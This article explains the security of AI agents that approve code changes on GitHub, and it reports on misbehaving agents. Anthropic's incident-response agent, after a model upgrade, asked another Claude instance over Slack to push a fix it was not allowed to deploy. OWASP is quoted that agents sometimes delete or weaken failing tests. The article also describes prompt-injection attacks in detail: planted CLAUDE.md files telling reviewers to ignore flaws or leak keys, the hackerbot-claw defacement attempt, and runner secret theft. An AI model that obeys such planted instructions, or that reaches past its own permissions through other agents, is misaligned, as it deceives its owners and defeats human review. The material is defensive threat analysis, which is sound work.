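# AI agents that write or approve code: tampering, stolen credentials and layered safeguards

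## What an AI code reviewer is allowed to do and what it holds

An AI code reviewer is a software agent that uses a large language model to read and judge proposed changes to a program's code. Early tools only left comments for a human to consider. By the spring of 2026, several companies were letting an agent's approval replace a human's on changes they considered low-risk. On 1 September, GitHub announced that customers of its code-hosting service could give its own AI reviewer, Copilot, the same power (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Often another agent wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls this "closed-loop AI review", meaning that AI both wrote and reviewed the change, whether or not a human also reviewed it.

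An AI code reviewer has a kind of trust that companies used to give only to employees. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes such a reviewer at Rewind, a company that backs up other firms' data. Rewind accepted the gravest risks in writing because each one "requires several independent safeguards to fail at once". Whether such safeguards are independent depends on what the agent may do, which secrets it holds and whose text it reads.

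### From pull request to production

A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. The software that customers use comes from one line of that history, the main branch. To change the main branch, a developer or an agent edits a separate branch and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those edits to the main branch after checks and review.

Branch protection, a set of rules that an administrator attaches to the main branch, enforces this wait. One rule, described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, requires a set number of reviewers to approve a change before anyone can merge it. Another requires approval from the people or teams listed for given paths in a file named CODEOWNERS, which blocks nothing until an administrator turns on that rule. GitHub reads the file from the base branch, the one that the pull request would change, so an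 author cannot remove an owner by editing CODEOWNERS in the same request. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the file itself must also have an owner for the repository to be fully protected.

Alongside the review, automated checks build the code, run its tests and scan it for known flaws. They run on a runner, a machine set aside for such jobs, which may also carry out the AI review. Each check reports a status, and branch protection can require the check to pass before the code is merged. But GitHub counts "skipped" and "neutral" as passing, along with "successful", and anyone with write permission can set the status of any check unless an administrator has tied it to a specific app.

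Once the conditions are met, somebody merges the pull request, which puts the change into the main branch. The company then deploys the change by building the new version and putting it on the servers that customers use. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, a merged change reaches production in 12 minutes on average, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026). That leaves little time to notice a bad change after the merge and stop it before it goes live.

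### Write, approval and merge authority

Getting a code change into the main branch involves three separate powers. Write authority is the power to change code, approval authority is the power to give a change its required review, and merge authority is the power to put the change into the main branch. In principle, a coding agent needs only write authority, and a reviewing agent needs only approval authority.

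GitHub's permissions do not fully separate these three powers. An approval counts towards the requirement only if the reviewer has write permission, which also lets them turn on automatic merging. Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default, so an agent using an administrator's account is exempt too. To separate the powers, a company has to add rules, such as a list of who may push to the main branch.

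Companies give AI reviewers different amounts of authority. Rewind's reviewer posts an approval just as a colleague would, but the engineer still merges the change. North stresses that "auto-approve is not auto-merge." Stark writes that a human also clicks the merge button at the software company Ona. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline named RADAR that can merge changes written by bots with no human review, after a delay in which a person may still object.

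When automatic merging is on, an AI reviewer's approval can trigger a merge even if the reviewer has no authority to merge. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that once an administrator allows auto-merge in a repository, someone with write permission can select it on a pull request that still lacks a review or a check. GitHub then merges the pull request as soon as the last requirement is met. Suppose an engineer opens a pull request at 10:00 that needs one approval and a passing test run, and selects auto-merge. The tests pass at 10:04 and the AI reviewer approves at 10:06. GitHub merges at once because the approval was the last missing requirement, and at Intercom's average pace the change is live by about 10:18. Rewind prevents this for code written by a bot by requiring a human to merge it by hand.

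An author might also add code after the approval. Administrators can have GitHub dismiss an approval when later commits (saved sets of edits) alter the change, and Copilot's approvals lapse when new commits arrive. GitHub also cancels auto-merge if someone without write permission pushes new code to the pull request, but this rule doesn't cover people who have write permission, including attackers using stolen credentials that grant it.

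### What the reviewer holds and reads

The agent must prove its identity to GitHub before it can post an approval. It can do this as a GitHub App, an identity for a program that an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The reviewer's software signs a request with the app private key, a long-lived secret, and GitHub returns an installation token, a credential that expires after an hour. The token carries every permission the app has, on every repository in that installation, unless the software asks for less.

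The app's key stays valid until someone revokes it. GitHub calls it the app's "single most valuable secret" and warns that an attacker who reads it can keep authenticating as the app. A thief can use the key to make new tokens until somebody notices, whereas a stolen token works for at most an hour.

The reviewer may also be able to reach other secrets, depending on where it runs. Review bots on shared runners often have access to secrets that belong to the whole organisation, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security group. Intercom, since renamed Fin, runs its reviewer separately, in short-lived, isolated containers (sealed-off environments for a single program), according to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*. Each container has read access to the code and the proposed change, and a connection to the companies that supply the models.

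The agent also reads a policy file that sets which changes it may approve and which need a human. Rewind's policy file lists authentication, secrets, encryption and the approval rules as protected paths, where an AI approval can never replace a human one. Copilot instead has a setting that lets administrators choose which paths it may approve.

An agent reads instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as guidance from the repository's owner. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts its secure-coding guidelines in them, as Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Copilot's reviewer has taken account of AGENTS.md since June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). At Rewind, ordinary code enforces the policy file whatever the model concludes, whereas an instruction file only influences the model. Because that influence extends to every session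 that loads the file, OWASP wants changes to instruction files to get the same scrutiny as changes to the build system.

Finally, the reviewer reads the change itself, along with its title, description and comments. In a public repository, a stranger may have written all of this text, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a pull request might correct a spelling mistake in a manual and also add a comment, hidden from the finished page, telling AI reviewers that the security team has cleared the change and they should approve it. A human reviewer would find this note odd, but a language model receives it as the same kind of text as its owner's instructions and may follow it.

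### How far adoption has gone

Intercom reported in April 2026 that its agent approved over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. In a talk that spring, reproduced in DX's *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, an Intercom engineer had put the share at around 17% and said the company wanted to pass 50%. Also in April, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reported that figure for the web-hosting company Vercel. The monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, includes Vercel's sign-up flow and customer dashboards and receives over 400 pull requests a week.

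Rewind's share was about 40% in June. That figure covers two weeks, and the reviewer's verdicts had no effect during the first. Routine version updates to internal libraries also raised it, and North expects it to settle somewhat lower. Meta operates at a larger scale. By May, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, with a peak of over 25,000 reviews in a day.

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that Claude writes. Clinton puts it at about 80%, and the company's October 2026 securities filing put it at over 90% for September. Clinton also says that an internal agent merges more than half of all code, while some entire codebases still require strict human approval.

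These companies all chose to publicise what they had done, and public repositories give a more mixed picture. Greptile, which sells AI code review, reports in *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* that the share of pull requests detectably written by agents grew from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review or only an agent's, though maintainers may have looked without leaving a trace. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of merged agent pull requests in July and August 2026, but its sample was only 268.

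*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, and that the share of projects merging all their agent-written changes unreviewed has been falling. The findings probably conflict partly because they were calculated differently. The 84% figure pools all pull requests, so a few projects with many agent pull requests can dominate it, whereas *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project before comparing them. Unreviewed merging therefore looks common among agents' pull requests overall, even though the typical project rarely does it.

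Copilot's new setting could change that, because a company can now let an AI approve code without building its own reviewer. The setting is off by default and still in preview.

### Why companies handed over approval

The companies give much the same reason, which is that agents had made code quick to write and human review had become the bottleneck. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the lines of code in each change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Wang's *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) reports that at Assembled, another software company, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents.

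Some add that human reviews were not catching much anyway. Before the change at Vercel, reviewers approved over half of pull requests without a single comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Intercom points out that humans had approved every product change that later caused an outage. Both companies also report few reversals of code their agents approved.

The delays are well documented, and they are a fair reason to stop asking senior engineers to review spelling corrections. The argument from silent approvals is weaker, because a review without comments may mean either that nobody looked or that there was nothing to object to. Required human review also forces a thief with one developer's credentials, or one dishonest employee, to get a second person's approval, a benefit that comment counts do not capture. OWASP advises against treating AI approval as a substitute for human review at all.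 If a company replaces the second person with an AI reviewer, an attacker only has to subvert the AI.

There are three ways to do that, all among the thirteen failures in Rewind's risk assessment. An attacker can alter the files that govern the agent, so that it approves changes its owner meant for a human to see. An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials and post approvals in its name, without the model reading anything. Finally, the agent can approve a malicious change even when its files and credentials are intact, because it missed the harm or followed instructions hidden in the text.

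## Listing the ways an AI approver can fail

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could do it, what defenses they would face and what could still go wrong. An attacker's existing capabilities determine which of the three attacks on an AI approver they can use.

SLSA, a standard for protecting the software supply chain, sorts adversaries by what they can do. A contributor can propose changes, a maintainer can also alter a repository's security controls, and an administrator of the hosting platform can bypass those controls. The threat model for Apache Magpie (2026), a set of agent tools that open-source maintainers run on their own machines, also lists what each attacker cannot do. For example, a malicious reporter can send any email but cannot read the project's private list of security issues. Without such limits, every attacker seems able to do anything,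 and the list of attackers doesn't help in choosing safeguards.

### Who might attack, and from where

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who can open a pull request. On a public repository, that can be almost anyone. *GitInject* (2026), which studies prompt injection against AI agents in automated build pipelines, describes two ways such an outsider can attack the agent. One is to write instructions into the pull request's description, which the newest models increasingly resist. The other is to add an instruction file to the outsider's own branch. The runner fetches the proposed code before the review starts, and the agent's software then loads the file as though the repository's owner had written it.

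An outsider has no authority to write to the repository or approve anything. But the agents in *GitInject* held a token with write access and could run commands on the runner, so an outsider who steers one can use its powers. Some projects require a maintainer to approve each run of the agent. This blocks the attack only if the maintainer refuses, because approval doesn't make the run any safer.

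A thief who takes over a developer's account gets the developer's write permission. If an AI can give the required approval, the thief can open a pull request in the developer's name, wait for the AI to approve it and then merge it.

An insider has the same access legitimately and also knows which changes escape human review. SLSA gives the example of a company that exempts documentation from two-person review and identifies it by file extension, so a malicious program named help.md can skip that review. SLSA also warns that a reviewer who controls a bot that can review code can supply both halves of a two-party review. It says the common remedies are to bar bots from writing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviews when they do.

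Insiders with administrator rights are even more dangerous because they could remove a branch protection rule, push a change and restore the rule. Magpie's list also includes a negligent insider, who means no harm but loosens a security setting or pastes confidential text somewhere public.

A company that buys its AI reviewer also has to consider attacks on the vendor. If the vendor holds the app's private key, an intruder in the vendor's systems could approve changes for every customer that has installed the app. A company that builds its own reviewer avoids this risk but usually still depends on a model provider. Magpie treats the provider as trusted and leaves its security to the provider's threat model. Most companies have little choice but to do the same, but they should write down the assumption because they may have no other safeguard against a compromised provider.

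Finally, the agent itself belongs on the list, even if nobody has attacked it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security of GitHub's agent workflows, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. Anthropic has seen similar behavior from its incident-response agent, which could write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, Clinton writes, the agent contacted another Claude instance that could write code and asked it over Slack to push the fix. A required human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

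It may be hard to tell whether an agent in such a case has followed a hidden instruction or made a mistake. Magpie uses a guard program that inspects the agent's commands before they run and applies the same checks in both cases.

### Rewind's thirteen failures

Rewind drew up its list by asking how the reviewer could fail. According to North, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, requires a risk assessment of this kind before deployment. Rewind identified thirteen failures, and North names seven:

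- The reviewer approves a flawed change.
- The reviewer approves a malicious change.
- Someone compromises the reviewer's credentials.
- Someone tampers with the policy file.
- A model upgrade quietly makes the reviewer's judgement worse.
- The list of suppressed warnings grows until the reviewer is blind to a real problem.
- The reviewer misses a risk that is small in size but still matters.

Only the malicious change, the compromised credentials and the altered policy file require an attacker, but an attacker could also exploit the other failures, such as the suppressed warnings. Rewind's engineers mark the reviewer's comments as useful or not, and each week a manager or senior engineer decides which kinds of warning to silence. An insider who repeatedly marked accurate warnings as not useful might get that kind of warning silenced. Rewind limits the damage by having each suppression expire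 after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

The model upgrade is easy to leave off such a list because it changes none of the company's own files. Ona counts a change of model as a material change to its approval policy, according to Stark, and its head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the reviewer's prompt or criteria. Anthropic's incident also followed an upgrade, which is a reason to take this failure seriously.

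Rewind rated each failure's likelihood and worst credible impact, recorded the mitigations and then rated the remaining risk. That risk was Low or Minimal for all thirteen failures, on the scale the company uses for all its risk assessments. Rewind accepted the risk of the few high-impact failures because several independent safeguards would have to fail at once, and it also named compensating controls for them.

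Readers cannot check that reasoning because Rewind has not published the assessment. North does not name the other six failures, say which ones had a high impact or list the safeguards that Rewind counted against each. North also does not define the scale, so it is unclear how likely a "Low" risk is. Companies have good reason to keep these documents private, since they show attackers where to look for weaknesses. As a result, though, another company can reuse Rewind's list of failures but not its ratings.

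The early results do not fill the gap. North reports no incidents or reversals linked to an approved change, but the reviewer's approvals had counted for only a week. Rewind was merging about forty pull requests a day, so even if the reviewer had covered every repository, five working days at a 40% approval rate would give only about 80 approvals. If 3.7% of approvals were bad, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no bad ones among 80. Humans agreed with about 99% of the approvals they reviewed, but these were presumably ordinary changes, so the result is weak evidence about changes written to deceive the reviewer.

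North's account gives enough detail to test one case, in which a thief uses an engineer's credentials. Rewind requires a human to merge a bot's code, but a human author can merge a change alone once the AI has approved it. The thief would count as the human author, so as long as they stayed away from protected paths, the AI's review could be the only obstacle.

### Writing down what each safeguard leaves open

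A sentence saying what could still go wrong is more useful than a rating. Extra CODEOWNERS is a project that lets an app stand in for a human code owner on paths where a company allows it. GitHub's own code-owner rule doesn't permit this substitution. The project's *Threat model* lists thirty threats, each with a control and a residual risk, the risk that remains after the control is in place. The project treats these residual risks as part of its security contract with users.

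Anthropic instead starts from its controls and requires each one to address at least one of three threats that Clinton names: a compromised agent that introduces a malicious change, poisoned dependencies that an agent trusts, and a greater volume of ordinary vulnerabilities. This exposes controls that serve no purpose, but it won't reveal a threat that has no control, as starting from the threats would.

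One row of the Extra CODEOWNERS table covers an author who edits the approval rules so that their own pull request can pass. The control is to read the rules from the base commit, which the pull request cannot change, and to require a human's approval for changes to the rules. The residual risk is that a merged rule change governs every later pull request, so an attacker could loosen the rules in one request and exploit them in another a week later. Only the human who reviews the first request can prevent this, because reading from the base commit only stops a request from approving itself.

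Another row covers a trusted app that an attacker has taken over. A company can limit the app to certain paths and owners, and keep the most sensitive paths for humans. In the table, the app is "intentionally trusted to approve" within those limits, so the attacker can approve anything there. According to the same row, letting the app approve only pull requests with a "routine" label is not a further safeguard, because the permission that lets an app submit a review also lets it change labels, so the attacker could add the label.

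Some of the residual risks depend on settings that an administrator can look up. For example, an administrator can stop another program from faking the required check by tying that check to the Extra CODEOWNERS app. The risk remains in any repository where the rule identifies the check by name alone. A company can find those repositories by inspecting their settings, which a risk rating of "Low" would not have prompted it to do.

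As of July 2026, Extra CODEOWNERS's *Project status* (2026) describes the software as pre-release and unsupported for production. The main obstacle is that Extra CODEOWNERS evaluates a pull request, but GitHub attaches the result to a commit, and two open pull requests can share the same latest commit. For example, one might propose merging that commit into an experimental branch, where the app is allowed to approve it, and the other into the main branch, where it is not. A success on the first can then appear on the second until GitHub notifies the service and the service withdraws it. The project can shorten that period but cannot eliminate it, and had recorded no live test of the behaviour. It advises production users to keep GitHub's own code-owner rule switched on. The table is a good model for documenting threats, but it is not evidence that the design works in practice.

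A company can also test the threat model against its past incidents before it lets an AI approve anything. Magpie's maintainers used their draft threat model to decide which of about forty past issues, code changes and scanner alerts counted as security problems. Three of the draft's statements would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had in fact fixed, so they narrowed those statements. A later review narrowed two more.

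Neither SLSA nor Magpie offers much help with an AI that works as designed and still approves a malicious change. SLSA lists two relevant threats, a reviewer who is tricked into approving bad code and a reviewer who approves without looking, and says it does not currently address either. Magpie's model assumes that a competent, honest maintainer reads what the agent produces, so it no longer applies if the maintainer approves the output without properly reviewing it. Magpie's maintainers have deliberately not built automatic merging without a human, and would require a separate threat model before doing so.

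### A payments repository with six safeguards

Suppose a company keeps its payments code in one repository. The code that issues refunds is a protected path, but the AI may approve changes to less sensitive code, including a small library that formats bank account numbers. An attacker could send refunds to the wrong account by changing either the refund code or the library.

The company has six safeguards. It reads its approval rules from the base commit, requires a human's approval on protected paths, runs an AI review and runs automated tests. A person other than the author must then merge the change. The company releases the new version to 1% of customers first and can roll it back.

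The table shows which of these safeguards survive each of the three failures. A safeguard "survives" if it could still stop or limit the harm. In the first failure, a busy colleague approved an earlier pull request that removed the refund code from the policy file's list of protected paths. In the second, a thief has the private key for the AI reviewer's app. In the third, the files and the key are safe, but the attacker has hidden the change in the library and the AI approves it.

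| Safeguard | Altered policy file | Stolen app private key | AI approves a malicious change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules read from the base commit | Lost: the base commit now contains the altered rules | Survives: the thief cannot loosen the rules and use them in one request | No help: the rules let the AI approve the library |
| Human approval on protected paths | Lost for the refund code | Survives if GitHub enforces it; lost if only the reviewer's software does | No help: the library is not a protected path |
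| AI review | Survives, unless the attacker also altered its instruction files | Lost: the thief posts approvals without running the model | Lost |
| Automated tests | Survive | Survive, unless the key also lets the thief report test results | Survive if a test covers the altered behaviour |
| Human merge | Survives if the person reads the change | Survives if the person reads the change | Survives if the person reads the change |
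| Staged release with rollback | Limits the harm if someone notices the wrong refunds | Limits the harm if someone notices the wrong refunds | Limits the harm if someone notices the wrong refunds |

The altered policy file removes two seemingly separate safeguards at once, because reading rules from the base commit and requiring a human on protected paths both rely on that file being correct. If the attacker had tried to change the policy file and the refund code in a single pull request, the base-commit rule would have stopped them.

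Whether a thief with the stolen key could approve changes to protected paths depends largely on which software enforces the protection. If only the reviewer's own software applies the policy file, as at Rewind, the thief could bypass it by sending an approval straight to GitHub. GitHub's code-owner rule would still require a human's approval if it is on and covers the same paths. Either way, the thief would probably target the library, where the AI's approval is enough.

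Only the last three safeguards can help against a malicious change to the library, and each has a weakness. OWASP warns that tests offer no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both them and the code, and that agents sometimes delete or weaken failing tests. An attacker who steers the coding agent could therefore supply a harmful change with passing tests.

Requiring a person to merge the code ensures that someone is present, but that person may see the AI's approval and click merge without reading the code carefully. GitHub enforces this requirement for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which cannot approve or merge a pull request. A company can copy that rule much more easily than it can make people read carefully.

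The staged release takes effect only after some customers have the bad version. If the company pays 20,000 refunds a day, spread evenly over its customers and the day, 1% of customers receive 200 a day. If someone notices the problem after six hours, about 50 refunds have already gone to the wrong account. Rolling back the code protects later customers but does not recover the money already sent.

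The table also lists each failure as if it happened alone. An attacker with an administrator's account could switch off branch protection, which would also remove the required approvals and tests. It takes a separate check to find out whether one event can disable several safeguards and how likely that is.

Even so, the company can now state the library's residual risk. A malicious change will reach 1% of customers if the AI misses it, no test covers it and the person who merges it does not read it. A named manager could accept that risk in writing. The company could also make the library a protected path, but then a person would have to review every change to it, including changes to how it formats an account number.

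## Protecting the files that tell the reviewer what to do

An attacker who can rewrite the reviewer's rules doesn't have to deceive the model about the code. They can alter the policy file to widen what the AI may approve, as in the payments example. They can also edit an instruction file to leave security code to another team, and the AI may then not mention a flaw it would otherwise report. Both kinds of file are usually plain text in the repository, so anyone who can propose changes to the code can propose changes to them too.

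### Ways to change the rules

The most direct way for an attacker to change the reviewer's instructions is to open a pull request that contains its own instruction file. The flaw is in the software around the model, which trusts a file because of its name and location without checking who wrote it.

As with approval rules, an attacker can get a harmful instruction merged first and exploit it in a later pull request. A line telling the reviewer that the security team handles password checks separately looks routine, and a busy colleague might approve it along with some corrections to the setup guide. Nothing in the later pull request would then show why the reviewer missed the problem.

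An agent can even write the harmful instruction itself. It might read a hostile bug report during one job and add a line to an instruction file. A reviewer that loads the file the next day would treat the line as the owner's guidance, although a stranger composed it. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an attempt at a version of this attack in February 2026 at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. The attacker opened an issue that asked a Claude agent, whose job was only to sort incoming issues, to add a new owner for every file to CODEOWNERS. The agent refused, and the line would have had no effect anyway because the named owner didn't exist.

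Exceptions weaken the rules more slowly, often without anyone intending harm. Each time Rewind's managers silence a noisy warning, the decision is reasonable, but together these decisions can leave the reviewer with little to report. An exception can also be very broad. One setting in Extra CODEOWNERS removes its built-in protected paths for every installation that a copy of the service handles.

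An approval also depends on code and prompts outside the files that contain rules. At Rewind, North writes, a few hundred lines of TypeScript turn the findings of more than a dozen specialist reviewers into a verdict. A change to that code, or to a specialist's prompt, can turn a refusal into an approval while the policy file stays the same. The Extra CODEOWNERS project found this problem in its own repository, where a pull request could edit the program that checks whether the pull request's author had signed off the commits. The project hasn't finished an independent checker yet, so it treats the current one's result as evidence for a human reviewer and doesn't rely on it to block a merge.

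### Eleven attacks on live workflows

The best evidence on pull requests that include their own instructions comes from *GitInject*, which attacked real GitHub workflows. For each run, its software created a new repository, installed an AI workflow, opened a malicious pull request or issue and waited for the agent to finish. It then inspected the result and deleted the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using the coding agent Cline and agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded.

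The workflows were close to what companies install. The researchers used the vendors' published configurations with one change. They changed the event that starts Google's workflow so that the workflow could use the repository's secrets when reviewing an outsider's code, an option Google documents with a security warning. As of September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's agent alone.

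Some of the instruction files told the agent to find a credential and publish it in its review. Others only told the reviewer what to ignore. In one test, the pull request added a module that checks secret tokens for a website. The module took slightly longer to compare tokens when more of a guess was correct, so an attacker could work out the token by measuring the delay. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file telling the reviewer not to question comparisons in security code, because a separate team reviewed them. Claude obeyed and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same review without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

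Both kinds of instruction-file attack worked on seven of the nine models tested and failed on the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. In ten of fourteen direct comparisons across the seven vulnerable models, the same request worked in an instruction file but failed in the pull request's description. For example, a request for Google's API key succeeded on all three Gemini models in a GEMINI.md file but failed on all three in the description.

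Vendors have evidently trained their models to treat strangers' text more cautiously, but that training helps little if the software presents the text as the owner's. Better models may solve part of the problem, since the two that resisted were the newest that the researchers tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. But both attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the study. The study doesn't cover later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Some models newer than those in the study are still open to attack in other roles. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, built an exploit that worked against Claude Code and Codex when they were searching for vulnerabilities and running on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others.

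The researchers also moved two of the Claude attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Instruction files worked in all five runs on each of the three platforms. Descriptions failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face a description obtained the token in all five runs and misled the reviewer in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a stranger's text from its owner's settings, but did not confirm this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results are limited evidence about those companies' own review products.

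Exact wording made no difference in this test. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them succeeded as instruction files and failed as descriptions.

On GitHub, each attack either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five, but five runs are too few to establish how reliably an attack works. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still work up to 43.4% of the time, and one that succeeded all five times could work as little as 56.6% of the time. An attack with a 20% chance of success would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't justify letting outsiders supply the models' instructions.

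### Why simulators missed the attacks

Testing a reviewer in a simulator takes fewer resources than creating and deleting real repositories, but it can miss attacks that work on GitHub. *GitInject* compared its live results with the predictions of three established simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Of the fourteen combinations in which the attack succeeded on GitHub, AgentDojo missed ten (71%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen.

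The simulators did not reproduce the runner, so they missed these attacks. In a simulator, an agent may obey the attacker and look for a credential, but the simulated machine has none, so the simulator records a failed attack. The simulators also didn't reproduce how the agent's software loads CLAUDE.md as the owner's guidance, which was the main weakness in the live tests.

Overall accuracy hides this failure. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, better than AgentDojo's 73.9%, because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 55 of the 69 did. AgentDojo also raised eight false alarms, mostly because it did not imitate protections on the real runner.

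Live tests can also mislead if the tester uses the wrong account. The researchers tried an attack that used a failing test's error message to trick a repair agent into moving a release label to unreviewed code. It worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. When they repeated it as an outsider, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information the workflow needs when the code comes from someone else's copy of the repository. The researchers' criticism of simulators applies only to these three, which were not built for this purpose. A simulator that imitated the runner could do better.

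### What the countermeasures cost

*GitInject* then tested countermeasures against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave GitHub's token in the fetched code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
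| Remove Markdown files from the fetched code | 4 | 3 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Combine the token, command and Markdown measures | 4 | 2 |
| Add the trusted-author rule to that combination | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token out of the fetched code had no downside in these tests, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI agent. But it protects only the token. Restricting commands doesn't help when the reviewer has instructions to ignore a flaw, because it can omit the flaw from its review without running a command.

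Removing files in Markdown, the plain-text format used for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, stops the instruction-file attacks in the study, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation. A Markdown filter would also miss the custom commands that Google's agent can load from files in a different format, and the custom tools written in Python and TypeScript that Anthropic's agent supports. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use these.

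The trusted-author rule stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would not stop a thief using a developer's account or a harmful file already merged. It also denies automatic review to the people whose contributions most need checking. For a project that must review outsiders' code automatically, the researchers recommend the combination of safeguards that leaves two attacks working. One uses a description that misleads the reviewer, and the other uses a very long description to run up the owner's bill, at about $1.11 per pull request.

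All nine attacks still worked when the AI had no authority to merge code, because the study counted a misleading review or a stolen credential as a success in itself. Removing that authority does limit the harm if a person reads the code before merging it. It helps much less if the AI's approval decides whether the code is merged.

### The attempt to rewrite a CLAUDE.md file

A real attacker tried the same method in February 2026. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that presented itself as an autonomous security research agent. The account attacked at least seven public repositories and took over the one for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Another target was ambient-code/platform, where Claude reviewed pull requests automatically. There, the account opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of project guidance in CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface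 the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment saying the request was approved and ready to merge.

The workflow made this easy because any GitHub user could start it, it fetched the stranger's version of the code, and it instructed Claude to read CLAUDE.md as the project's main instructions. It also had permission to write to the repository. Anthropic's documentation warns against allowing all users to start the agent, and none of its examples combines these settings. The workflow's log contained a security warning about the bypassed permission check.

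Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and opened its review with a warning about the file. The bot tried again with a subtler version written to look like ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused that too. After reading the list of changes, it noted that the CLAUDE.md it had loaded was the pull request's own version. This case suggests that a model can sometimes tell such a file from one the owner wrote, provided the file is among the changes under review, although *GitInject* argues that it cannot. If the harmful instructions had already been merged, the list of changes would not have shown them.

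A second safeguard would have stopped part of the attack. The workflow let Claude read pull requests and post comments, but not edit files or make commits. If Claude had obeyed, it could still have posted the false comment, but it couldn't have defaced the front page.

The refusals are weak evidence that such a reviewer is safe. The first request was conspicuous because project owners rarely want a reviewer to deface their front page, and even the subtler one required Claude to add banners and commit them. The instruction in the *GitInject* file, to leave comparisons to another team, looked much more like something an owner might write, and that attack succeeded every time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

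An attacker can also keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful prompt injection in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% in only ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, Haiku's figure would imply a success rate of about 8% per attempt, and the model would refuse two attempts in a row about 84% of the time. So even a fairly vulnerable model would probably have refused both of hackerbot-claw's attempts. Against another project, the bot tried six times in 18 hours, refining its method as it went.

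Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes project files that can run code after a developer has marked a project as trusted but before the agent receives its first request, so the model has no chance to refuse. Anthropic's GitHub agent had a flaw of this kind. According to Rapid7, a security company, it read a list of tool programs from the pull request's branch and enabled all of them, so an outsider could run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets.

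### Loading rules from the base commit

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74 by restoring the list of tools and the folder with Claude's project settings from the branch the pull request would change. The pull request's author can still propose new settings, but they don't apply until someone merges them. Anyone who has pinned their workflow to an older version should update it, according to OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. A company should also check whether its version restores every CLAUDE.md file in the repository.

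The base-commit rule in Extra CODEOWNERS applies the same principle to its policy file and to CODEOWNERS. This is a strong defense against a pull request that changes the rules for its own review, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to the text.

In July, GitHub (2026) took the opposite approach with Copilot's reviewer, which now reads its custom instructions from the head branch, the one that contains the proposed changes, instead of the base branch. According to GitHub's documentation, this lets developers test new instructions in the same pull request before merging them. That is useful for a reviewer that only comments. But if an administrator lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number, whoever opens a pull request can also write instructions for one of its approvers.

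No published test shows how often this would work, since *GitInject* didn't include Copilot. Administrators who turn on Copilot's approvals should leave every instruction file off the list of paths it may approve. A company that lets Copilot approve all Markdown files because it considers documentation harmless can easily overlook that these include AGENTS.md.

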